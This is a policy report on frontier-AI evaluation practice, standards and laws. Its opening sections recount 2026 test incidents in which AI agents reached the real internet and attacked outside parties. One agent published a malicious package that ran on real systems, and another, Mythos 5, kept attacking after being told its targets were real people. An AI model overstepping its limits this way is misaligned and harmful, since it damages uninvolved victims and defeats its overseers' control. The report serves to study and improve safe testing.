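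### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, during one of the company's own tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests by Irregular. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that turned out to match a real web domain, and the models could reach the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts four cases involving Claude, all in tests by the same partner. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Irregular maintains that the companies' disclosures all stem from one faulty scenario, which would mean there were fewer separate mistakes than announcements.

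The Irregular cases are weaker evidence about the models than the AISI cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that the testers told the models they had no internet access, so a model that found a matching website had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

The accounts differ on what went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI blame a misconfiguration. A source told Axios that the internet access was there for realism, and that the companies involved hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular calls the access unintentional. But it now plans to document each test's set-up with its clients "to prevent future misunderstandings", which fits the source's account. Both explanations could be true if the people who built the scenario and the people who wrote the model's instructions had different set-ups in mind.

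### Which rules changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had made three changes. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most testing could resume. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. Irregular paused the affected tests too. The table compares what three organisations have done or promised.

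| Rule | AISI | OpenAI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Staff must justify internet access for each test | Promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access | Promised new protocols |
| Scope | Extra checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route | Promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers | Plans to document each set-up with its clients |
| Live monitoring | In place for cyber tests | Mandatory when models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning | More manual review, and a call for better tools |
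| Notice to others | Told GitHub and contacted other affected parties | Promised a clearer process | Made sure affected parties were told |

The entry on OpenAI's monitoring comes from the trade publication SecurityWeek, and the promises come from OpenAI's statement of 4 August. Most of the changes outside AISI were still plans when the companies announced them, so they are hard to judge.

Isolation is probably the most important of these rules, because it works even if the model ignores its instructions. Telling an agent what it can't do is easy and worth doing, but Kumari reports that Mythos 5 kept attacking in AISI's later experiments after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment has to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Under this rule, containment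 can't depend on the good behaviour that the test is measuring.

Monitoring is hard because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do suspicious things. Irregular found its incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. A monitor that caught every such run and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. A network rule avoids much of this problem because software can block every address that isn't on an approved list without determining whether an attack is part of the exercise.

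Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from its own records and found three incidents, but the scan missed a group of tests that also had internet access. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, among those tests. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic was again relying on a Claude model to judge Claude models.

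Victims can learn what happened from searches like these, but only afterwards. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

Short deadlines may make all of this worse. Irregular usually has to run thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. Earlier complaints about short access were about how much an evaluator could find, but a rushed evaluator also has less time to check whether a made-up company name belongs to somebody.

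### Telling the people affected

Before publishing its report, AISI contacted GitHub, which hosts the targeted project. Together they removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had dealt with. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. AISI, a government evaluator, had therefore broken a company's rules through invented identities, as testers with dummy accounts do, but nobody at AISI had decided to do so.

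AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and told OpenAI about its model's part on 3 August, a day before going public. Six days may be reasonable for a complicated investigation, but a maintainer reviewing malicious code needs a warning within hours. None of the organisations' announcements set a deadline for telling outsiders. OpenAI's planned review would be an obvious place to set one.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, praised AISI's response and called the institute "a good group" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But one critic complained to The Record that Irregular's account gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the corrections and offered no way to verify them.

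An outside investigation can address some of that criticism. AISI said it intended to have METR review its incident, and Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the Claude cases over eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. This is much more access than an invited evaluator normally gets.

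### Is there a shared protocol?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no protocol that all the main developers and evaluators have adopted. Irregular promised a white paper on secure testing, including rules for internet access, but gave no publication date. OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said the institute wasn't trying to impose requirements.

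Governments have begun to publish guidance on safe testing, such as *Securing AI testing environments* on the Australian government's cybersecurity website. But written guidance only helps if it covers the relevant danger. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the International Network's guidance on 23 July, two days before the agents began to misbehave. AISI belongs to the Network, so it was up to date with the field's written norms.

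A shared protocol could settle questions that each pair of organisations now has to negotiate: who approves internet access, who can stop a run, how soon an evaluator must warn a third party, and who pays for any damage. In its account of the AISI tests, The Record reported that such incidents had raised questions about liability. A developer that supplies an unfiltered model and an evaluator that connects it to the internet can each blame the other.

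### Protecting the people who do the testing

Testers can be harmed even if the model never leaves its sandbox. Some have to write prompts in the voice of a suicidal child and read the replies. Some of Meta's contractors feared they might help create or save illegal material, which suggests that they lacked clear instructions for that situation or didn't trust the ones they had.

The reforms after July 2026 don't address this. AISI's three lessons, Irregular's list and OpenAI's planned review are all about agents, networks and communication between organisations. That focus is understandable after a hacking incident, but it leaves the guidance on safe testing incomplete.

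Under a reasonable duty of care, the employer would tell testers before they start which subjects they will face, and let them refuse some without losing pay or shifts. It would limit how long anyone spends on the worst material and offer counselling that is kept confidential from managers. Testers would also need a written rule, prepared with a lawyer, for handling replies that may be illegal, so that nobody has to decide alone whether to save a copy. These protections matter most for contractors, who may worry that they will lose the job if they complain.

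Developers can reduce people's exposure to disturbing material by having software play the user, as Anthropic did in its tests of OpenAI's models. Some exposure remains because someone still has to check the automated grader against human judgement, and the disputed answers are often the disturbing ones. A smaller sample also helps. If 1,000 prompts about self-harm would answer the question, sending 10,000 exposes people to more of this material for little extra knowledge.

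## Who writes evaluation norms down, and what do they leave out?

An association of the largest AI developers, a handful of government institutes and the international standards bodies have written most of the guidance on AI evaluation. They describe automated tests of a model's abilities in some detail but have written much less about testing a product's protections, which is what Meta's contractors and the watchdog groups were doing. As a result, neither side in the dispute over dummy accounts can cite a document that settles it.

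### From a survey to written guidance

In their 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what developers of very advanced AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, use red teams and let third parties audit their models.

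The survey items were broad enough to make agreement easy. Experts could endorse "red teaming" whether they had in mind one afternoon of it or six months. The survey therefore shows a near-consensus among respondents on which tests should exist, but not on how to run any of them.

Company promises came next and were nearly as general. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, agreed in spring 2024 to consider the results of internal and external evaluations, according to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024). This working paper, mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, found later that year that evaluations of general-purpose models still had no standards or best practices to meet. Most of the documents below date from 2025 and 2026.

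### Who wrote what

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has published four technical reports on frontier frameworks, which it says reflect a consensus among its member companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced its draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guidance partly on AI 800-2. NIST is also preparing a standard, which it outlined in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). Two other efforts are the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing and the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities.

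| Document | Who writes it | What an evaluator gets from it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Member companies, by agreement | Descriptions of how developers set thresholds, test abilities, add protections and use outsiders | Published; advisory |
| NIST AI 800-2 | NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with public comment | Practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Draft of January 2026; voluntary |
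| NIST testing standard | NIST first, then standards committees | Definitions and a general framework for planning tests | Still an outline in July 2026; voluntary if adopted |
| Network guidance | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Steps for running an existing automated test | Published July 2026; advisory |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | National delegations to a joint committee | Concepts and methods for testing AI systems | Published part by part; voluntary |
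| AILuminate | MLCommons working groups | A fixed set of prompts and a grade | In use; voluntary |

The Forum mainly records what developers do. Its report on capability tests, for example, describes comparing a model with other tools, testing the hardest steps on the way to causing harm, and simulating a whole threat. A new evaluator can learn a lot from such descriptions, but they list options without requiring any of them, so a company can choose the easiest one without breaking a rule.

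CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at outside evaluators. CAISI drew on its work with leading US developers and on measurement research, then took comments from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

MLCommons writes its norm down as a test rather than as advice. The test, AILuminate, sends a chatbot prompts from a list of hazard categories, including suicide and self-harm. It grades most systems by comparing their rate of bad replies with that of reference models. A middle grade therefore shows that a chatbot is about as safe as those models, but not whether any of them is safe enough.

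### How a NIST draft becomes a standard

NIST calls its planned testing standard a "zero draft" because it comes before the formal procedure. NIST says it picks a topic with public input, publishes an outline, writes a draft, revises it after more comments and hands the result to a standards body.

NIST will first submit the draft testing standard to the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. If the US committee proposes the draft and the subcommittee takes it up, national delegations will rewrite it by consensus, and NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than any ordinary contributor. The subcommittee is also responsible for the 42119 series, which has a planned part on red teaming that could eventually cover some of what other guidance leaves out.

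NIST announced the project in March 2025 and took comments on the outline until 12 September. On 30 July 2026, the project's page still listed only an outline for testing, while its other draft, on documenting models and data, had reached full text. In August NIST opened another consultation, on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method organisations can use to design assessments for their own purposes. By then NIST had released two new drafts on evaluating AI in about seven months but had not yet published the standard.

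The outline for the standard is deliberately general. NIST wrote that the field "is developing too rapidly" for a specific technical standard, so it plans to define terms and explain how to choose methods. The definitions are useful. They distinguish verification, which checks whether developers built a system to its specification, from validation, which checks whether the system meets the needs of its intended use.

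The argument over parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens shows the difference between verification and validation. A tester who received an alert after the three-hour delay would have verified the feature, but the feature could still fail validation for a parent who needs a warning immediately. OpenAI and Common Sense Media were partly arguing about different questions, and shared terms might have made that clear sooner.

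NIST also plans to clarify the term "red teaming", which it says AI developers use inconsistently with one another and with other fields. A company would struggle to meet a standard for red teaming if its auditor defined the term differently.

### One test, step by step

The Network's guidance is the most practical of these documents for a new outside evaluator. For example, a school district might hire an evaluator to find out which of three chatbots responds best to messages from a 14-year-old in crisis.

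The evaluator starts with the purpose, which here is to compare chatbots so that the district can choose one. France's evaluation institute, whose advice AISI summarised alongside the Network's guidance, recommends asking at this point which results would change the next decision. If the district will buy the cheapest chatbot regardless of the results, it doesn't need to pay for an evaluation.

Next, the evaluator has to define exactly what the test measures. The district wants to know how the chatbot tends to reply, which is a question about propensity, and whether its teen protections work, which is a question about safeguards. The Network's guidance covers neither. The nearest question it covers is about ability, namely whether the model behind the chatbot can recognise from a teenager's message that she is in danger and write a suitable reply. The evaluator can follow the remaining steps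 for that narrower question.

The Network wants a precise definition, a list of what the test excludes and separate measurements for separate skills. Here the evaluator might score whether the model notices the danger, withholds information about methods, and suggests help available where the teenager lives. With a single combined score, a model that gives a hotline number after every message could appear to be good at noticing danger. The evaluator should also include messages from teenagers who are merely sad or bored. Trained crisis counsellors could answer the same messages, since the Network recommends considering a human baseline.

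The next step is to choose a test. The Network assumes that evaluators will use existing tests, and recommends that they survey public benchmarks, read some of the questions and record what each benchmark is said to measure. Evaluators should reject a benchmark if every leading model already scores near the top, because it can't distinguish between them, and be wary of one whose questions may be in the models' training data.

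The evaluator may get stuck at this step. A benchmark of single, explicit statements would miss the slow, indirect conversations that chatbots handled worst in the Stanford test. If no public test contains such conversations, the evaluator has to write a new one, and the Network's guidance doesn't cover how to do that.

Once there is a suitable set of 500 conversations, the evaluator designs the protocol, meaning all the test's procedures, from the wording of prompts to the scoring. The scoring has to be identical for all three models. The prompts can differ, since a model may do badly only because an instruction doesn't suit it. But this evaluator should keep the prompts the same, because the Network also wants conditions close to real use, and real teenagers don't write a different message for each brand of chatbot.

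The evaluator also has to decide whether software can do the grading. The Network warns that evaluators who automate grading may be tempted to measure whatever software can score easily. For instance, software can check whether a reply includes a phone number much more easily than whether it would keep a frightened child talking. If a language model does the grading, human experts should check a representative sample.

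For elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, the Network suggests dividing the test into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. A test of 500 conversations could be split into 5, 370 and 125.

The split protects the final score from tuning but makes it less precise. If a model handles 90% of conversations well, 125 conversations give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for all 500. The evaluator might then be unable to tell the best two chatbots apart. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says a large test needs a smaller share for tuning. A test of crisis replies probably needs a smaller share too, because the evaluator would use the tuning set mainly to fix the grader's instructions, not to get the best possible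 answers from the model.

### How to combine repeated answers

The Network tells evaluators to run several trials per item and to explain how they combine the results. How they combine them can matter more than the difference between two chatbots. In the table, two invented chatbots are tested five times on each conversation, and each gives a good reply 90% of the time. Chatbot A fails at random, with a 10% chance on every reply. Chatbot B always fails on the same tenth of the conversations and never on the others.

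| A conversation counts as a success if... | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of the five replies is good | 99.999% | 90% |
| most of the five replies are good | 99.1% | 90% |
| all five replies are good | 59.0% | 90% |

An evaluator could honestly report that A is nearly perfect or that it fails two conversations in five. The first result comes from counting a success if any of five answers works. That rule makes some sense for a programmer who can generate five answers and keep the one that works, but not for a teenager who gets one reply and can't tell whether it is bad.

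Two models can each fail a tenth of the time, one at random and the other always on the same tasks. A developer can find out what those tasks have in common and fix the problem, whereas random failures could affect any user. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy hides this difference. It reports more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, with five runs per task, which showed that models became much more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025 but only slightly more reliable. GPT-4o seems to have been more like the second model when the Center for Countering Digital Hate repeated its prompts.

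The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to report how severe failures are, since an average counts a clumsy reply and a dangerous one equally. Their evidence comes from AI agents doing tasks, and they describe it as preliminary, but both points apply at least as strongly to conversations about suicide.

### Running and debugging the test

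The Network advises starting with a small trial run to find mistakes before the full test. During the full test, the evaluator should keep every input, reply and grade, along with the model's version and settings. An evaluator using a consumer app often can't do this, because the app may not show which version is answering and the company can change it partway through.

Debugging mostly means reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. A grader can mark down a model for a fault in the test itself, such as a broken template that leaves out the user's age. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil-rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards or away from areas because of race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that people who checked the raw data by hand found invented content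 and template failures that automated scoring had missed.

The evaluator should also check whether a model's reasoning mentions a test, and whether the company hosting the model is running a weakened copy. A score far below the developer's published results on the same test would be a warning sign.

The district can then have three scores with margins of error. But the Network leaves interpreting results out of its guidance, so the evaluator gets no help with the district's next question, whether 90% is good enough for a school. NIST goes further in the third part of AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting. The Princeton comment indicates that this part includes advice on keeping claims within what the evidence supports. That advice still wouldn't tell the district how many bad replies to accept, and it probably shouldn't, because the answer depends on what the pupils would use instead and who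 else is looking after them.

### What the Network left out

The Network excludes six kinds of evaluation:

- safeguard tests and red teaming, including automated tests of refusals
- tests of AI agents
- assessments that need an expert to judge whether a model works at a professional level
- propensity tests
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, which try models on long, messy tasks in realistic settings.

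The Network did this because it was writing for new outside evaluators, who will probably begin with automated tests. It recommends combining these tests with other methods, and points readers to other organisations' work on agents, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. But it gives no such pointers for safeguard or propensity tests, the two kinds the school district needed. AISI says the Network's plans for further guidance give particular attention to agents.

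Because of this gap, the Network's guidance neither recommends nor condemns most of what Meta's contractors did, which was to test safeguards by hand. The guidance is also a poor standard for judging the project because it was published a month after WIRED's report and at least eleven months after the contractors started. And because the Network was writing for outside evaluators, it didn't discuss whether a competitor should be one.

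Some of the advice still applies. Any tester can write down a test's purpose and what it measures before starting, keep complete records, and check the grades. Meta could have done all of this while using invented children, but careful measurement wouldn't have answered the objections to its secrecy.

### Is there guidance for covert tests?

NIST has tested AI more broadly than AI 800-2 suggests. Its ARIA programme combines tests of a model's claimed abilities, red teaming, and field tests of how people use an application. According to the NIST evaluation plan, teams take part by submitting their own applications. NIST (2025) defines an application as a system to which the agency "is given API access" (access through a developer interface). ARIA is therefore a model for red teaming by invitation, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to see what an ordinary account receives.

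Singapore's AI safety institute has come closer to addressing the watchdogs' problem with a piece on testing whole systems instead of models. According to AISI, it discusses how to build a realistic test environment, choose representative conversations and combine human and automated graders. A watchdog could use this advice to plan a test with teen accounts, but would have to look elsewhere for rules on permission.

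Written rules on permission exist, but they were made for other situations. GAO's 2007 account covers covert tests of federal agencies, Longpre and colleagues designed their safe harbor for public-interest research, and AEF-1 sets minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. A watchdog or a company could borrow from each of these.

A useful guide would have to cover questions that a guide to benchmarks can ignore: when testers are justified in giving a false age, how they can keep an invented child's messages from setting off a real emergency response, how soon they must tell the company about a dangerous fault, and who may see the replies. It would also have to cover whether a competitor gets the same freedom as a charity.

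### Who gets a say

Anyone can email their views to NIST, which also collects them through listening sessions, a working group on AI standards and its AI consortium. In practice, the people who respond are those with the time and expertise to read a technical draft.

In its comment on the testing outline, the Forum asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It compared such systems with software that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. The X-ray software takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so its makers can list most of the ways it might fail. Nobody can do that in advance for a model that people use for tasks as different as homework and hacking. The Forum therefore recommended an appendix based on practices such as those in its own reports, and supported taking the result into the international standards process.

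The technical argument is sound. It is also an example of how common practice can become a consensus standard. Developers describe what they do, a government agency adapts the description, and an international committee adopts it. The committee can still change the text, but whoever supplies the first detailed version strongly influences what the others discuss.

The Frontier Model Forum's practices also concern severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An appendix built from them could cover those subjects very well but omit risks to a child with an eating disorder. The Forum, the developers' own association, did ask NIST to distinguish between models and finished systems, and noted that some risks only appear in the application people use. This is the main technical argument for testing through consumer accounts.

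The Forum also recommended measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is reasonable for attack plans like GAO's, but harder to apply to a teenager in crisis. A chatbot can hurt her by the way it talks to her over several weeks, and a search engine offers no obvious comparison.

Other business groups cared more about how strict the standard would be. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed NIST's plan for a general framework because it would not mandate particular methods. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the standard should support innovation and competitiveness as well as public confidence.

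NFHA and 17 other civil-society organisations, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and UnidosUS, praised AI 800-2 but wanted it to address civil rights explicitly. In areas such as housing, lending and healthcare, they asked for tests of whether a system treats people differently because of race, sex or disability, and whether its results are worse for some groups even when it treats everyone alike. They also asked for human review, red teaming and field testing in these areas, and for advice on what to do when a test finds harm.

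NFHA argues that the most important decisions come at the start, when an evaluator chooses what to measure. A technically perfect test can miss the worst harm if nobody chose to measure it. The school district's evaluator could act on this with little effort by sending the same crisis messages with only the teenager's stated race, sex or disability changed. This could show whether the chatbot sends one girl to a doctor but tells another to get more sleep, which the average score doesn't reveal.

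None of these commenters specialises in children's safety, although children's groups may also have written to NIST. We may not find out, because CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but they may be subject to disclosure. Submissions on the testing standard, by contrast, become part of the public record. Public submissions are better for a document that may define accepted practice, because readers can compare what each group asked for with what it got.

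The Network is harder to influence from outside because government institutes agree its text among themselves. It met industry leaders and civil society organisations in Seoul in July, but only after completing the guidance. No AI company is a member, which gives the Network an advantage over the Forum.

### Is it too early for standards?

Paskov and colleagues give the clearest case both for and against standards. They want standards, but warn that these could be "potentially even harmful if not paired with adaptivity". The warning applies only to standards that don't adapt, so it isn't an argument for waiting. A rigid standard adds work for evaluators when there are already too few of them, and may discourage them from trying better methods. It can also make people feel safe, so they pay less attention to risks the standard doesn't cover.

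Both dangers are real in this field. If a standard written in 2024 had approved open internet access for cyber tests, AISI might have been even slower to reconsider that access. A company whose chatbot scores well on a standard set of single prompts can present the score as proof of safety even if the chatbot fails in longer conversations.

The case for standards starts from how easily results change. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which the wording of questions or the structure of a test changed a model's score substantially, and in which one science test gave noisy results over ten runs with the same wording. If two evaluators use different wording, settings and graders, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a safer model. Evaluators who share methods can also check each other's results and reuse each other's software, so they spend less time rebuilding the same test.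 Paskov and colleagues call this ease of reuse portability. The EU's Code of Practice has since adopted the other three qualities they wanted in evaluations, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Paskov and colleagues propose a task force of independent experts within the EU's institutions to keep standards current. It would update them about every twelve months, or sooner if something changed, and say where a standard doesn't improve safety. They acknowledge that bureaucracy could slow the task force down and that it might struggle to match industry salaries. NIST's experience suggests that pace is the harder problem. About twelve months, a full update cycle under the proposal, passed between the close of comments on NIST's outline and the autumn of 2026, and the formal international procedure hadn't begun by that summer.

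The definitions in a general framework go out of date more slowly than test questions do, but a more general standard also rules out less. An evaluator could follow every definition in NIST's outline and still test a chatbot with 60 badly chosen prompts.

It seems more sensible to standardise what evaluators report before how they test. A rule could require every report to give the model version, the safeguards in force, the number of trials, the length of access and how people checked the grades. This would add little work and leave evaluators free to invent new methods. It would have helped in several earlier disputes, including the one over the linked accounts in the ChatGPT for Teens test. According to AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly argues that evaluators should share as much as they can about their purpose and methods, and withhold only details that would help an attacker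 or spoil the test.

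## When does an evaluation norm become binding?

A company can ignore published guidance on testing without breaking any law. The guidance gains legal force when a statute refers to it, when a company has to hire an auditor to check its work, or when a court decides that a careful developer would have followed it. California, Illinois, New York and the EU have passed laws on the most advanced models. These laws mostly let developers choose their own tests, and they deal more with catastrophes than with what chatbots tell teenagers.

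### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier framework if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's full text.

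This clause only requires the developer to describe its approach to best practices. The law doesn't define those practices or require any particular one, so a company could probably comply by writing that it consults the Frontier Model Forum's reports and uses what it finds helpful. The rule on outside testers is similar. In the codified version, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it could apparently report no involvement and still comply.

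A developer's stronger duty is to comply with the framework it has published. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises to have outsiders test every new model for biological risks and then skips the test, it breaks the law, while a rival that never made the promise doesn't. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The law partly offsets that by requiring them to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, so the public can at least see when a company weakens its promises.

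SB 53 also turned a custom into an obligation. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. It then made publication compulsory. The law only encourages developers to match or exceed best practice in their reports on new models, so they have no equivalent obligation about the quality of what they publish.

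The law covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that helps one girl hide an eating disorder is far outside this definition. The UK AI Security Institute's accident of July 2026 would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report either, because nobody was hurt and the agents deceived a stranger, while the clause on deception concerns models that deceive their own developer.

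### The EU's rules for evaluations

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers should carry out the evaluations the AI Act requires. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts, according to their statement on a Future of Life Institute website.

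Besides internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, for example with jailbreaks, and to use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques for getting a model to show what it can do. The state of the art is a more demanding standard than common practice. If every developer relied on single prompts while a better method existed, they would all fall short of the Code despite following common practice.

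Before a developer puts a model on the market, qualified independent outsiders must evaluate it in addition to the company's own staff. The developer has to give those outsiders:

- access, including, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods
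- enough computing power, staff and engineering support.

The developer also can't store or analyse the outsiders' prompts and results without their permission. Testers therefore have one less reason to work in secret, since a company could otherwise watch a known tester's account.

The Code gives 20 days as an example of adequate time, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. But OpenAI has signed the Code, and the four business days it gave SecureBio with Astra are a fifth of what the Code suggests. OpenAI would need to explain the difference, for example by showing that other outsiders had longer to study the same risk.

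One of the two exceptions to the rule requiring outside evaluators applies when a developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in practice because qualified evaluators are scarce.

The other exception covers a model that is as safe as, or safer than, an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must raise no materially different dangers and score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible increases. A new flagship model would rarely qualify, so the exception mainly suits smaller or cheaper versions. Its weakness is that a model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference without a full assessment, provided there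 are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

A developer can rarely use a competitor's closed model as the reference, because doing so requires the model's parameters and everything else needed for a full assessment. Claiming that its model is no worse than a competitor's is therefore not a way to avoid outside testing. However, the Code lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the ways to gather information about a risk. This partly supports Meta's defence of benchmarking, but not its use of invented children.

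Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't listed. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act. Signing doesn't fully protect a company either, since adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues.

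In July 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might influence expectations worldwide. Its influence on child safety will probably be smaller. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Public mental health appears only among the examples a developer should consider when looking for other risks.

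### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, after California and New York had passed similar laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definitions of a large developer and a catastrophic risk match California's. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

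The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, reports on new models and the audit itself. The duty to report safety incidents is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it. The audit is therefore narrower than Levi and colleagues suggest when they describe it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

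The developer chooses its auditor, and the Act doesn't name a body to accredit auditors. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company finances, but the ones for AI safety are still forming, so in the first years each auditor will have to decide for itself many of the questions that standards would normally settle.

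The rules on independence are more specific. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A court might decide that Accenture's business of promoting Anthropic's tools gives it a financial interest in Anthropic, or might read the phrase as covering only shares and similar investments.

Auditors get a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This improves on the invited tests of 2026, in which OpenAI decided what its assessors could see. A developer can still make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It must publish the report within 30 days but can redact it, and the copy it sends to the attorney general is redacted too. The fine for failing to get an audit is at most $1 million the first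 time and $3 million after that, which is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

The largest limitation is that auditors measure companies against the companies' own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes. Suppose a framework says that staff will send a new model 60 questions about biological weapons and release it if it refuses 50. An auditor can confirm that they did so and that the model passed. The auditor can also use the report to recommend better procedures for following the framework, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 60 questions were enough.

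This kind of audit is still useful, because a company that skips its own tests under commercial pressure is a serious danger and outsiders currently have little chance of finding out. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior safety staff have the authority to do their jobs.

### California's verifiers and New York's missing audit

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they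 qualify. It can also suspend or remove designated organizations for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

An earlier draft gave the state a larger role. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a new commission that would publish two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and a more demanding one based on emerging best practices. The final law has no such commission. The agency must still consider existing standards, and it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

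The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, nobody can sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Registration mainly makes auditors identifiable and open to complaints. It doesn't show that they are good at testing AI, which is the purpose of designation under SB 813.

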